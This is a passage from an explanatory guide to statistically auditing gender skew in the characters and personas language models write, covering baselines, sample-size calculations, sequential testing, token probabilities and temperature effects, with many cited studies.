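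The choice of baseline should probably depend on the purpose of the text. Personas that stand in for real workers in market research ought to resemble the workforce of the country concerned. Fiction doesn't have to, and the case for parity is stronger there, at least in occupations such as medicine where neither gender is rare. An auditor who only wants to know which of two models writes more male doctors doesn't need to settle this, because changing the baseline moves both skews by the same amount.

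### Points, odds ratios and regression

Take a model that makes 70 percent of its doctors and 1 percent of its nurses men. In the American workforce of 2025 the shares are 58.3 percent for physicians and 12.7 percent for registered nurses. In percentage points, the skews are:

doctors: 70 − 58.3 = +11.7

nurses: 1 − 12.7 = −11.7

The two are equal in size, but the second is a much more drastic change. The model has removed just over a quarter of the women from medicine and more than nine tenths of the men from nursing. An odds ratio registers the difference. The odds of a man are the number of men for each woman, and the odds ratio divides the model's odds by the baseline's:

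doctors: (70 ÷ 30) ÷ (58.3 ÷ 41.7) = 2.33 ÷ 1.40 = 1.67

nurses: (1 ÷ 99) ÷ (12.7 ÷ 87.3) = 0.0101 ÷ 0.1455 = 0.069

An odds ratio of 1 means no skew. For nurses, the inverse of the ratio is easier to read. The odds that a nurse is a woman are about 14 times as high in the generated text as in the workforce.

Odds ratios are harder to picture than percentage points, and they can make a change sound larger or smaller than it is. In the OLMo 3 study, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times those of the base model after the first stage of later training, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. A ratio of 3.14 would lower an occupation's male share by 27 points if the base model wrote 70 percent men (to about 43 percent), but by only 9 points if it wrote 95 percent men (to about 86 percent). Part of the effect may also come from the prompts. The base model can't follow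 instructions, so Gadhia and colleagues gave it the opening of a narrative to continue, while they gave the later versions a request. This difference doesn't affect the rise from 2.31 to 3.14, since all three later versions received requests, but the confidence intervals for the three stages overlap widely.

To describe a pattern across occupations, which neither measure does, auditors use a regression. They plot each occupation with its workforce share on the horizontal axis and the model's share on the vertical axis, then fit a line. Between nurses and doctors, the workforce share rises by 45.6 points and the model's share by 69, so the line through these two occupations has a slope of 69 ÷ 45.6 = 1.51. A slope of 1 would mean that differences between occupations are as large in the model's output as in the workforce, so a slope above 1 means that the model exaggerates them.

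The intercept shows whether the model shifts every occupation in the same direction. It is informative only if the auditor measures it in the middle of the data, because at a workforce share of zero it describes an imaginary occupation with no men. Midway between nurses and doctors, where the workforce share is 35.5 percent, the line gives a model share of 35.5 percent too. This model therefore has no uniform shift, and all of its skew is exaggeration. If it had instead made 24.4 percent of its nurses men, both occupations would be 11.7 points too male, so the slope would be 1 and the shift would be 11.7 points.

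A straight line can predict a male share above 100 percent. For example, software developers are 79.7 percent men, and the line fitted to nurses and doctors predicts that 102 percent of the software developers the model writes about would be men. A logistic regression avoids this by fitting an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 100 percent.

### The audit of 41 occupations

*Generating the Modal Worker*, the 2026 study by van der Linden and colleagues, uses this method on the largest scale. They asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium to profile a worker in a given occupation "in the United States" by filling in seven fields: name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography. Each request had its own context and used the default temperature, and the prompt didn't ask for balance. They planned to generate 10,000 profiles per occupation with each model,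 except DeepSeek, for which they planned 1,000. That comes to about 1.27 million profiles, but the paper reports more than 1.5 million.

Van der Linden and colleagues call a significant uniform shift small if it is 0.5 to 3 points, moderate if it is 3 to 10 and strong if it is above 10. They chose these limits to fit the range of effects in their data, so the limits don't measure harm. The limits also apply to a shift across all 41 occupations. If they were applied to a single occupation, the 70 percent male share for doctors would be a strong skew compared with parity or the 2025 physician figure, and a moderate one compared with the 2011 workforce.

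The regression is on the share of women, measured at the median occupation, where women are about 36 percent of workers:

| Model | Shift in the share of women, points | Band |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +10.7 | strong |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +9.1 | moderate |
| Mistral-medium | +6.9 | moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 | −7.6 | moderate |
| All four pooled | −6.1 | moderate |

The pooled figure is odd, because three of the four models shift towards women and the paper's summary is that women are modestly over-represented. The likely cause is that the main results use a robust regression, which gives less weight to occupations far from the general trend. Gemini's most striking departures were towards women. Its software developers were 85 percent female and its engineers 78 percent, against 20 and 15 percent in the workforce. Giving such cases less weight removes much of the over-representation. In the ordinary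 regression in the paper's appendix, Gemini's shift is about 1 point towards women instead of 7.6 points away from them.

The ordinary regression also has much wider margins of error. For GPT-4, its 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0 to 22 points. Even millions of profiles cannot narrow this interval much, because the uncertainty comes from having only 41 occupations, which differ widely from one another.

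The evidence of exaggeration is firmer. All four models follow an S-shaped curve, with too few women in mostly male occupations and too many in mostly female ones. The paper describes the pooled slope, 1.17, as only slightly steeper than 1, but that seems to be an average over nearly the whole range, and a curve that must stay between 0 and 100 percent can't be much steeper than that overall. The curve is far steeper in the middle. By the pooled coefficients, moving from an occupation with 36 percent women to one with 46 percent raises the predicted share of women in the models' profiles from about 30 to about 62 percent.

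Such a steep curve suggests that the models come close to assigning one gender to each occupation, and the counts confirm it. The dominant gender's median share across occupations was 100 percent for DeepSeek and Mistral, 99 percent for GPT-4 and 89 percent for Gemini. Its share exceeded 90 percent in 31 of the 41 occupations for GPT-4 and in 20 for Gemini.

In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the dominant gender in the model's output was the minority gender in the workforce. Women were the dominant gender in 20 of those 27. Women are 23 percent of American chefs, yet all four models made most of their chefs women. Three of the four also made most of their doctors women, unlike the running example, in which most doctors are men. Men did dominate among truck drivers, construction workers and electricians.

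### How often a model writes 70 percent men

If a model usually gives an occupation a single gender, few occupations should have a split at least as even as 70–30 in either direction. The published figures set upper limits on how many do. GPT-4 had at most ten out of 41, since the other 31 were more than 90 percent one gender. For Mistral and Gemini, the limit comes from entropy, a measure of variety that is 0 when everyone has the same gender and 1 at an even split. A 70–30 split has an entropy of 0.88. Mistral's average was 0.15, so at most about seven occupations were that mixed or more. Gemini's average of 0.45 allows at most about twenty. The real workforce averages 0.66.

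These limits apply to one kind of prompt, a form that asks for a name and a gender before any biography. Free stories might vary more. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest testing whether a higher temperature, or asking for "a random" engineer instead of "a typical" one, would produce more variety. Free stories may still tend toward one gender, since in those that Chen and colleagues collected, the median occupation had a male share below 20 percent in every model.

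*Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) appears to contradict this, reporting gender differences of only about 2 percent across 25 occupations even before its mitigation method was applied. With the method, Claude wrote exactly 12 women and 12 men in 21 of the 25 occupations. A model that chose each character's gender independently, with equal probability, would produce that exact split only 16 percent of the time, or in about four occupations. This suggests that Claude was balancing genders across each set of characters, as in the alternating personas described earlier, so the result is weak evidence of what it would write for 24 separate users.

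An auditor who finds a male share of 70 percent should first check whether it is an average of extremes. If seven of ten prompt wordings always produce a man and the other three always produce a woman, the overall male share is 70 percent, even though no single wording produces men 70 percent of the time.

The choice of baseline matters most for a result like a true 70 percent, because it determines whether the model is skewed toward men or toward women. An auditor should therefore name the baseline before counting the stories. A model that made 99 percent of its doctors men would be skewed under every baseline in the table at the start of this section, since it would exceed them all by at least 13 points.

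## Why single stories hide a skew, and how many are needed

A single story in which the doctor is a man is very little evidence of a skew. A model that makes the doctor a man 70 percent of the time is only 1.4 times as likely to produce that result as a balanced model, which does so 50 percent of the time. An auditor who considered the two models equally likely before reading the story should raise the probability of the skewed one from 50 to 58 percent.

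Statisticians call this 1.4 a likelihood ratio. For a woman doctor it is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, and for independent stories we multiply the ratios. The most likely result of ten stories from the skewed model is seven men and three women, which gives 1.4⁷ × 0.6³ = 2.3. Even ten stories that match the skew exactly are only 2.3 times as likely from a model that makes 70 percent of its doctors men as from one that makes half of them men.

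The binomial distribution gives the chance of every possible count. If each of *n* stories has a male doctor with probability *p*, then

P(*k* men) = C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of orders in which *k* men and *n* − *k* women can appear. Ten stories from a balanced model have 1,024 equally likely sequences of men and women. Of these, 120 contain seven men, 45 contain eight, 10 contain nine and one contains ten, so the chance of seven or more is 176 ÷ 1,024, or 17 percent. The 70 percent model, for its part, writes five men or fewer 15 percent of the time. An auditor who reported a skew at seven men or more would wrongly accuse about one balanced model in six and would miss the skewed model 35 percent of the time.

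Comparing single stories doesn't help either. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, object to the common shortcut of querying a model once, changing something, querying it again and comparing the two answers. This shortcut can't detect the skew in doctors' gender. A story from the balanced model and one from the 70 percent model have doctors of different genders half the time (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7), the same rate as two stories from the balanced model.

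### How many stories a skew of a given size needs

The error in an estimated share shrinks as stories accumulate. Its typical size is the standard error:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

At a male share of 70 percent, the standard error is 14.5 percentage points for 10 stories, 4.6 for 100 and 1.4 for 1,000. The interval within 1.96 standard errors of the measured share contains the true share about 95 percent of the time, so 70 men in 100 stories give an interval of 61 to 79 percent. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide from Anthropic, Miller (2024) recommends printing the standard error beside every evaluation score.

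Before collecting anything, an auditor can work out how many stories the audit needs. That requires two choices. The false-positive rate is how often the test reports a skew when there is none, and the usual choice is 5 percent. Power is the probability that the test detects a skew of a given size when it is present, and the usual choice is 80 percent. If *p*₀ is the baseline and *p*₁ is the share the auditor wants to be able to detect, the number of stories is

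*n* = [1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

The 1.96 sets the distance from the baseline to the reporting threshold, so that a balanced model crosses the threshold only 5 percent of the time, counting both directions. The 0.842 sets the distance from the threshold to the true share, so that 80 percent of samples land beyond the threshold. For the doctors, the bracket is 0.98 + 0.386 = 1.366. Its square is 1.866, and dividing by 0.2² = 0.04 gives 46.6, so the auditor needs 47 stories.

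| True male share | Skew against 50 percent, points | Stories for 80 percent power | Stories for 90 percent power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 40 | 10 | 12 |
| 70 percent | 20 | 47 | 62 |
| 60 percent | 10 | 194 | 259 |
| 55 percent | 5 | 783 | 1,047 |
| 52 percent | 2 | about 4,900 | about 6,600 |

Halving the skew roughly quadruples the number of stories needed. The formula uses a normal approximation, which slightly underestimates that number for small samples. With 47 stories, an exact test gives a positive result at 31 or more men, or at 16 or fewer, and it detects the skew in the 70 percent model 78 percent of the time. With ten stories, it detects the skew in the 90 percent model only 74 percent of the time, and 12 are needed to pass 80 percent. Label errors raise the number of stories needed further, from 47 to 61 if the labeller gets 6 percent of each gender wrong.

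The number of stories needed also depends on the baseline. Detecting the skew of a 70 percent model takes 134 stories if the baseline is the 58.3 percent figure for American physicians, and more than 900 if it is the 74.1 percent figure for surgeons.

By this standard, the 75 stories per occupation that Chen and colleagues collected from each model are enough to detect a male share of about 66 percent or more (or 34 percent or less), but not a much smaller skew. The 360 ChatGPT narratives, which had a male share of 52.2 percent, were far too few to detect a skew that small. If 52.2 percent were the true share, a study of that size would detect the skew about 13 percent of the time, and it would take nearly 4,000 narratives to detect it 80 percent of the time.

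A test that finds no skew therefore doesn't show that a model is balanced. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) addresses this by reporting how large an effect the test could have missed. The study measured whether extra training changed traits such as self-interest in two open-weight models. When a comparison found no change, Kaplan reported the smallest range centered on zero that contained the whole 90 percent confidence interval. If 24 of 47 doctors in a model's stories are men, the 90 percent interval for the male share is 39 to 63 percent, so the skew is probably no larger than 13 points from an even split in either direction.

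### Finding doctors in ordinary conversations

Each of the 47 stories must include a doctor whose gender is clear. If one in a thousand real conversations includes such a doctor, an auditor reading a random sample needs about 47,000 conversations to find 47. Detecting a 60 percent share takes 194,000 conversations, and detecting a 52 percent share takes almost five million.

Those figures assume that the auditor picks out the doctors. An auditor who hasn't thought of doctors needs many more conversations. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 conversations contain a character with a gender, that one of those characters is a doctor, and that the other 99 are balanced overall. If the auditor counts the men among all 100, a 20-point skew in the doctors moves the combined share by 0.2 points, which takes about 490,000 characters, or 4.9 million conversations, to detect. Looking at the doctors separately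 takes about a hundredth as many conversations. When the relevant cases are a fraction *f* of those counted, analyzing all the cases together multiplies the required number by roughly 1 ÷ *f*², while separating the relevant ones first multiplies it by only 1 ÷ *f*.

Requesting stories about doctors avoids the dilution. This is probably the main practical reason audits use written prompts, even though they may not resemble what users ask for.

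### Repeated stories from the same prompt

The table assumes that the stories are independent. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, run each prompt many times in separate sessions and treat the answers as independent, but they note that nobody can verify this through a company's closed interface. If the assumption holds, 47 stories from one prompt are 47 independent draws for that prompt. But an auditor usually wants to describe how the model writes doctors in general, however a user might phrase the request. For that purpose, 47 stories from one prompt provide less evidence than 47 independent stories would, because they all share any peculiarities of that prompt's wording.

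How much less depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the part of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts:

ρ = variance between prompts ÷ (variance between prompts + variance within prompts)

With *m* stories from each prompt and *N* stories in total,

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

effective number of stories = *N* ÷ design effect

Take the earlier case in which one template gave 55 percent men and another gave 85 percent, and imagine that half of all possible wordings behave like the first and half like the second. The variance between wordings is 0.15² = 0.0225. The total variance at an average share of 70 percent is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so ρ is 0.107. An auditor who can afford 200 stories might divide them in any of these ways:

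| Wordings | Stories per wording | Design effect | Effective number of stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1.0 | 200 |
| 40 | 5 | 1.4 | 140 |
| 10 | 20 | 3.0 | 66 |
| 2 | 100 | 11.6 | 17 |

More stories per wording can't make up for having few wordings. As *m* grows, the effective number approaches the number of wordings divided by ρ, so ten wordings can never give more information than 93 independent stories here. If every wording always produced the same gender, ρ would be 1, and ten wordings would give only as much information as ten independent stories, however many the auditor collected. A reasonable compromise is to use many wordings with perhaps five stories each, which is still enough to estimate ρ.

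Correlations in published audits of other behaviours are often higher than 0.107. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines when models name individual people, the 20 answers to each prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery and undue agreement in Gemini models, treated 8,830 responses as independent and then reported that they were equivalent to about 1,716. Its confidence intervals should have been about 2.3 times as wide, although every main effect kept its direction after the correction. At the extreme, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten repeated ratings of the same item by a model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. Stories about doctors won't necessarily fall at either end of this range,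 because ρ depends on the behaviour and on how different the prompts are.

A pilot can predict how noisy a test design will be. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this on school-level maths problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. Pilot data from 15 other questions predicted that the ten-template design would be 3.49 times as noisy, and the measured ratio was 3.52. These figures are medians over 20 ways of splitting the data. Predictions from single splits were off by up to 16 percent, which is accurate enough for planning.

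Lowering the temperature can remove the scatter between stories, but Miller advises against it. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, every probability above one half becomes 1 and every other becomes 0. This removes the randomness within each question but triples the variance between questions. Similarly, a prompt that produces doctors of one gender in 70 percent of stories would produce them in 100 percent, so the auditor would consistently measure the wrong rate.

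### Testing many occupations

Chen and colleagues' design covers 106 occupations. If each occupation were tested separately at a 5 percent false-positive rate, a model that was perfectly balanced in all of them would still produce about five false findings of skew, and the chance of at least one would be 99.6 percent.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent significance threshold by the number of tests. Each occupation is then tested at 0.05 ÷ 106, or about 0.05 percent. The 1.96 in the sample-size formula becomes 3.50, so a 70 percent share requires 114 stories per occupation instead of 47. That is only about 2.4 times as many stories for a threshold 106 times stricter.

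Holm's method has the same guarantee and never detects less. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no skew. The auditor sorts the p-values and checks that the smallest is below 0.05 ÷ 106, the next below 0.05 ÷ 105, and so on until one fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method has a weaker guarantee, that on average no more than 5 percent of the reported skews are false. It finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × *k* ÷ 106, then reports the *k* occupations with the smallest p-values. If it reported 40 skewed occupations, about two of them might be mistakes. That seems acceptable for a broad survey of occupations, but a claim about one particular occupation needs the stricter guarantee.

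Neither method works if the auditor leaves out the tests that found nothing. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library for comparing models. To avoid this problem, the library corrects across every comparison in the analysis, including those a user might prefer not to report.

Selection also inflates the size of a skew. With 75 stories about each of 106 balanced occupations, the most male occupation would typically show a male share of about 65 percent by luck alone. An auditor who singles out the most extreme occupation should therefore measure it again with new stories. Kaplan did the equivalent after a preliminary run across seven traits showed a drop of about 18 points in one of them. The drop was 12 points with newly written questions. The first estimate was very imprecise, so some of the difference is probably noise, but one should expect the second estimate to be smaller.

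### Comparing two models

Two models need more stories than one model and a fixed baseline, because both shares now contain sampling error. For 80 percent power at the 5 percent level, the numbers are:

| First model's male share | Second model's male share | Stories from each model, about |
|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 50 percent | 93 |
| 70 percent | 60 percent | 356 |
| 70 percent | 65 percent | 1,377 |

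A 10-point skew against parity takes 194 stories, but a 10-point difference between two models takes 712 in total.

Giving both models the same prompts reduces the number of stories needed. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, because questions that are hard for one model are often hard for the other, and this shared variation cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Suppose one model writes about men 55 percent of the time under half of the prompt wordings and 85 percent under the rest, and a second model's rate is 10 percentage points lower under each wording. With 20 stories per wording, an auditor would need about 1,000 stories from each model to detect the difference if the models received different wordings, but only about 320 from each if they received the same ones.

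Applying the design effect from the previous calculation would be a mistake here. *Who Gets Named* makes the same point about its own model comparisons, where correcting for clustered prompts would have widened the intervals even though sharing prompts had improved precision. However, the auditor can use fewer wordings only if the gap between the models is similar under each one. If the second model wrote 30 points fewer men under one wording and 10 points more under another, the auditor would again need many wordings to estimate the average gap.

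A permutation test can check a difference without relying on the normal approximation. Suppose 70 of 100 doctors from one model and 55 of 100 from another are men. The auditor pools the 200 stories, splits them at random into two groups of 100, records the gap and repeats this thousands of times. A gap of 15 points or more appears in about 4 percent of the shuffles, so the difference is just significant. Rauba and colleagues use this procedure on a broader measure, the similarity in meaning between whole outputs. Their version would detect a change in gender only if it altered the similarity scores, and it would also pick up changes unrelated to gender. For a specific suspicion about doctors, it is better to test the male share directly.

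Kaplan also compares two samples from the same model, a check that takes little extra work. The true difference is zero, so any gap is noise. In Kaplan's data on self-interest, the typical gap was about 3 points, and the 95 percent interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, as expected. If an audit of stories often found a difference between a model and itself, there would be a fault in its sampling, labelling or statistics.

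### OpenAI's study of users' names

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, applied paired comparison to real conversations on a very large scale to test whether ChatGPT answered people differently depending on their names. The models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-mini, are long out of date, but the design is still instructive. The study measures how a model treats its users rather than whom it writes about.

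The researchers generated new answers to the first message of a stored chat, telling the model in some runs that the user had a typically female name and in others a typically male one. Another model, GPT-4o, then judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype. The researchers did not tell it which answer belonged to which name. In an earlier version they did, and it labeled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, often even after they had swapped the names.

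Random variation would still have made some pairs of responses look stereotyped. One user asked for "5 simple projects for ece", an abbreviation that can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose a model picks each meaning half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of the pairs, the woman will get childcare projects and the man engineering ones, and in another quarter, the reverse will happen. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the rate of reversed pairs from the rate of stereotyped ones, which gives zero in this case.

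Over random English chats, the net rate was below 0.1 percent for every model. It was higher for requests to write a story, at more than 2 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and under 1 percent for the others. Averaging over all chats therefore hid a problem that was at least 20 times as common in GPT-3.5 Turbo's stories as in its chats overall.

The table of sample sizes gives a rough idea of how many pairs are needed to detect a rate of 0.1 percent. Reversed pairs were about a tenth as common as stereotyped ones. If 0.10 percent of pairs are stereotyped and 0.01 percent are reversed, about 90 percent of these informative pairs point the same way, so ten of them are nearly enough. But only about one pair in 900 is informative, so getting ten takes about 9,000 pairs. The study used 20,000 random chats to estimate the rate, and 1.1 million distinct prompts across all its analyses.

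The same study looked for any consistent difference in style, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of features tested. With 100,000 prompts, the standard error of a 50 percent share is at most 0.16 points, so even differences of less than one point could be significant. In the 2025 conference version, Eloundou and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini's answer to the female name used more everyday language in 53 percent of pairs, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Nobody could notice this difference in a single chat, and it may not matter much across 100,000 either, since the judge's ratings of simple language agreed only moderately with people's, with a correlation of 0.48 against 0.86 for harmful gender stereotypes. An auditor with a large sample still has to decide which of the detectable differences are worth reporting.

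### Stopping early

Collecting a fixed number of stories is wasteful if the first 15 doctors are all men. But an auditor can't run an ordinary test after every batch and stop at the first significant result, because each test is another chance of a false alarm. With ten evenly spaced tests at the 5 percent level, the auditor would wrongly find a skew in about 19 percent of balanced models.

A sequential test lets the auditor check for a skew as often as they like. Using the likelihood ratios from the start of this section, the auditor begins with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.4 for every male doctor and by 0.6 for every female one, and reports a skew if it reaches 20. Under a balanced model, the average multiplier is 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1, so the stake has no tendency to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the auditor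 looks. Starting with nine male doctors in a row would be enough to report a skew, since 1.4⁹ is 20.7.

With a 70 percent share, the stake reaches 20 after about 38 stories on average. Splitting the initial stake between a bet on men and a bet on women covers a skew in either direction, but raises the average to about 47 stories, the same as the fixed sample. Unlike with a fixed sample, the auditor can carry on after an inconclusive start, and a larger skew ends the test sooner, after about 15 stories on average for a 90 percent share.

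*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that this procedure is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945, without its lower limit. Wald's full test also stops when the stake falls low enough for the auditor to accept the balanced model. For a bet on men alone, with a 5 percent false positive rate and 80 percent power, the full test needs roughly 25 stories on average if the share of men is 70 percent, and fewer than 20 if it is 50 percent. A test with a fixed sample size needs 37 stories for the same false positive rate and power.

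The weakness of this test is that the auditor has to guess the size of the skew. If the true share of men is 60 percent, a typical ten stories have six men and four women, which multiplies the stake by 1.4⁶ × 0.6⁴ = 0.98. The stake drifts up and down instead of climbing. It reaches 20 in about nine runs out of ten, but this can take a very large number of stories, and in the other runs the test never detects the skew. With a more cautious bet of 1.2 and 0.8, the test detects the skew after about 150 stories on average.

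*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that learns the bet from the data instead of relying on a guess. The test gives the same prompt to an earlier version of a model and the current one, and a program scores each answer between 0 and 1. A small neural network, trained only on previous batches, uses each score to bet on which version produced the answer. The stake grows if the network keeps identifying the versions correctly, and the test reports a change when the stake reaches 20. A tolerance setting makes every bet slightly less favourable, so that differences below a chosen size don't trigger a report.

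One test for whether two versions of a model behave differently has been tried on toxic language. The experiment used three open-weight models and ten altered versions of each, made by training away some of the safety behaviour. With up to 2,000 samples per run, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 in almost 80 percent of runs, and it needed fewer samples to detect larger changes. When it compared a model with itself, using different random seeds, it reported a change in less than 5 percent of runs.

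Richter and colleagues also reran an ordinary two-sample test after every batch. In 24 runs per model, it gave two false alarms (8.3 percent) for each of two models and none for the third. The betting test gave one false alarm (4.2 percent) for one model and none for the other two. These counts are so small that the mathematical argument against repeated peeking is much stronger than the evidence from this experiment.

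In stories about doctors, the score could be 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. Only mixed pairs, with one man and one woman, would count as evidence, because a same-gender pair would leave the stake unchanged. If 50 percent of the old version's doctors were men and 70 percent of the new version's were, half of the pairs would be mixed, and the stake would reach 20 after about 75 pairs with a well-chosen bet. The learned bet would take more pairs because it starts without the right multipliers.

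An audit of many occupations can run one such test for each and average the stakes. The average still has no tendency to grow if no occupation is skewed, so the same limit of 20 applies. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) studies how quickly combined tests of this kind can reach a decision. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) lets auditors choose the subgroups and the sampling plan as they go. An auditor could shift from nurses to surgeons when the early stories about surgeons look odd, without invalidating the result.

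Like any comparison with an earlier version, the behavioural-shift test would pass a model that made 70 percent of its doctors male both before and after an update. Richter and colleagues also say that their test isn't designed for highly isolated changes. A new skew that appears only in stories about doctors would be such a change, unless the auditor has chosen prompts about doctors.

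## Reading the model's probabilities instead of counting stories

Counting stories is a slow way to estimate a number that the model already computes. In the opening example, the model gave "his" a probability of 0.7 and "her" 0.3 after "The doctor put down", so the auditor can read off a male share of 70 percent directly. This requires either a model with public weights or an interface that returns token probabilities.

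Each gender has several tokens, so the auditor has to add up their probabilities. *Guilt by Association* (2026) sums the probabilities of "She", "she", "Female" and "female", each with and without a leading space, and does the same for the male words. Suppose the male words add up to 0.35 and the female words to 0.15, and the rest goes to ungendered words. The male share at that point is 0.35 ÷ 0.50, or 70 percent. The study then compares the female-to-male log-odds with those from a control prompt, which serves as another baseline. If the control gave both genders equal probability, the shift would be ln(0.15 ÷ 0.35) − ln(1) = −0.85, with negative values indicating a shift towards men.

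A single opening may give an unusual result, so *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) averages the log ratio of "he" to "she" over 51 sentence forms for each of 60 occupations. It then takes the absolute value of each occupation's result before averaging across occupations, so a lean towards men in one job can't cancel a lean towards women in another. However, the final score doesn't show which way the model leans.

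### How many stories a reading replaces

To estimate the male share over whole stories, an auditor can let the model write until the first gendered word, go back one token, and record *p*, the probability that a gendered word at that point is male. The average of *p* over many stories estimates the same share as counting the men, provided that the first gendered word refers to the doctor. With *n* stories and a male share of *s*, the count-based estimate has a variance of *s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *n*, while the average of *p* has a variance equal to the variance of *p* between stories divided by *n*.

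The number of readings needed depends on how much the text before the pronoun already determines it. If *p* is 0.7 in every story, one reading is enough. If *p* is 0.55 in half of them and 0.85 in the other half, as with the two prompt wordings earlier, five readings are about as precise as 47 counted stories. But if a first name comes before the pronoun, *p* will be close to 0.99 after "James" and 0.01 after "Maria". Replacing 47 counted stories then takes about 45 readings, a reduction that is hardly worth the effort.

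Reading the probabilities at the name instead is harder, because a model can choose among thousands of names, many of them several tokens long. Forcing an opening without a name avoids this problem but may measure a story the model would rarely write. The same objection applies to any fixed opening. If "he" has a probability of 0.007 and "she" 0.003, "he" gets 70 percent of their combined probability, but 99 percent of continuations use neither word at that point, and the doctor's gender could be split quite differently in those.

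Many commercial interfaces don't return the probabilities. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", although GPT-5.1 still returned some. According to another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI has withheld token probabilities for reasoning models, which write out working before their answer, since the first of them, o1-preview. Even with access, measuring the pronoun's probability might miss the skew, because a reasoning model can choose the doctor's gender while planning the story.

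An auditor who can't see the model's probabilities has to count stories, but can cut each one off soon after the first gendered word. This saves most of the computation needed for long stories without changing the probability that the doctor is male.

### From a probability to a share

The probabilities above describe sampling at temperature 1. At any other temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1 ÷ *T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For two options at 0.7 and 0.3 and a temperature of 0.5, the power is 2:

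0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 ÷ 0.58 = 84 percent

A temperature of 0.2 raises each probability to the power of 5 before rescaling, which turns a 70 percent male share into 99 percent. Greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token, turns it into 100 percent. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids greedy decoding for this reason and uses a temperature of 0.7, but even that would raise the share from 70 percent to 77. *SPAGBias* (2026) notes that a low temperature also widens the gap between a man and a woman when the two are almost equally likely. At a temperature of 0.05, a 51–49 split becomes 69–31.

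Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens, stopping once their probabilities add up to a chosen total. With top-p at 0.9, a 70–30 split stays the same, but a 95–5 split becomes 100–0.

A whole story need not follow this arithmetic, because temperature acts on tokens and not on genders. Suppose the model settles the gender by choosing one of five first names, "James" with a probability of 0.40 and four women's names with 0.15 each. The male share at temperature 1 is 40 percent. Lowering the temperature favors the likeliest name, which is a man's:

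| Setting | One pronoun, "he" at 0.7, percent male | Five names, "James" at 0.4, percent male |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 70 | 40 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 77 | 50 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 84 | 64 |
| Temperature 0.2 | 99 | 97 |
| Greedy | 100 | 100 |

The same model, given the same prompt, can therefore lean towards women at one setting and towards men at another.

In published measurements, temperature often has a smaller effect than the table suggests. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) collected short stories about 60 occupations from Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary left-to-right model. Women were the protagonists in 78.6 percent of stories at temperature 1 and 81.7 percent with greedy decoding. If the protagonist's gender had been a single draw with the same 78.6 percent chance of a woman in every story, greedy decoding would have produced only women. The difference was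 probably small because many occupations were already close to all women or all men at temperature 1, which left little for temperature to change. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* is consistent with this explanation, since it found no overall effect of temperature and several specialties were entirely one sex.

Gadhia and colleagues found a clear effect of temperature in OLMo 3. Each standard deviation increase in temperature multiplied the odds of a female character by 0.71, so the odds at temperature 1.0 were roughly 0.4 times those at 0.2. A higher temperature pulls a lopsided split towards even, so one would expect this drop in a model that mostly writes women. However, the regression fits one temperature effect to all 15 occupations, and in the mostly male ones the same rule predicts that the odds should rise. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language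 models* (2026) found only modest shifts in pronoun choice between temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7 in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model.

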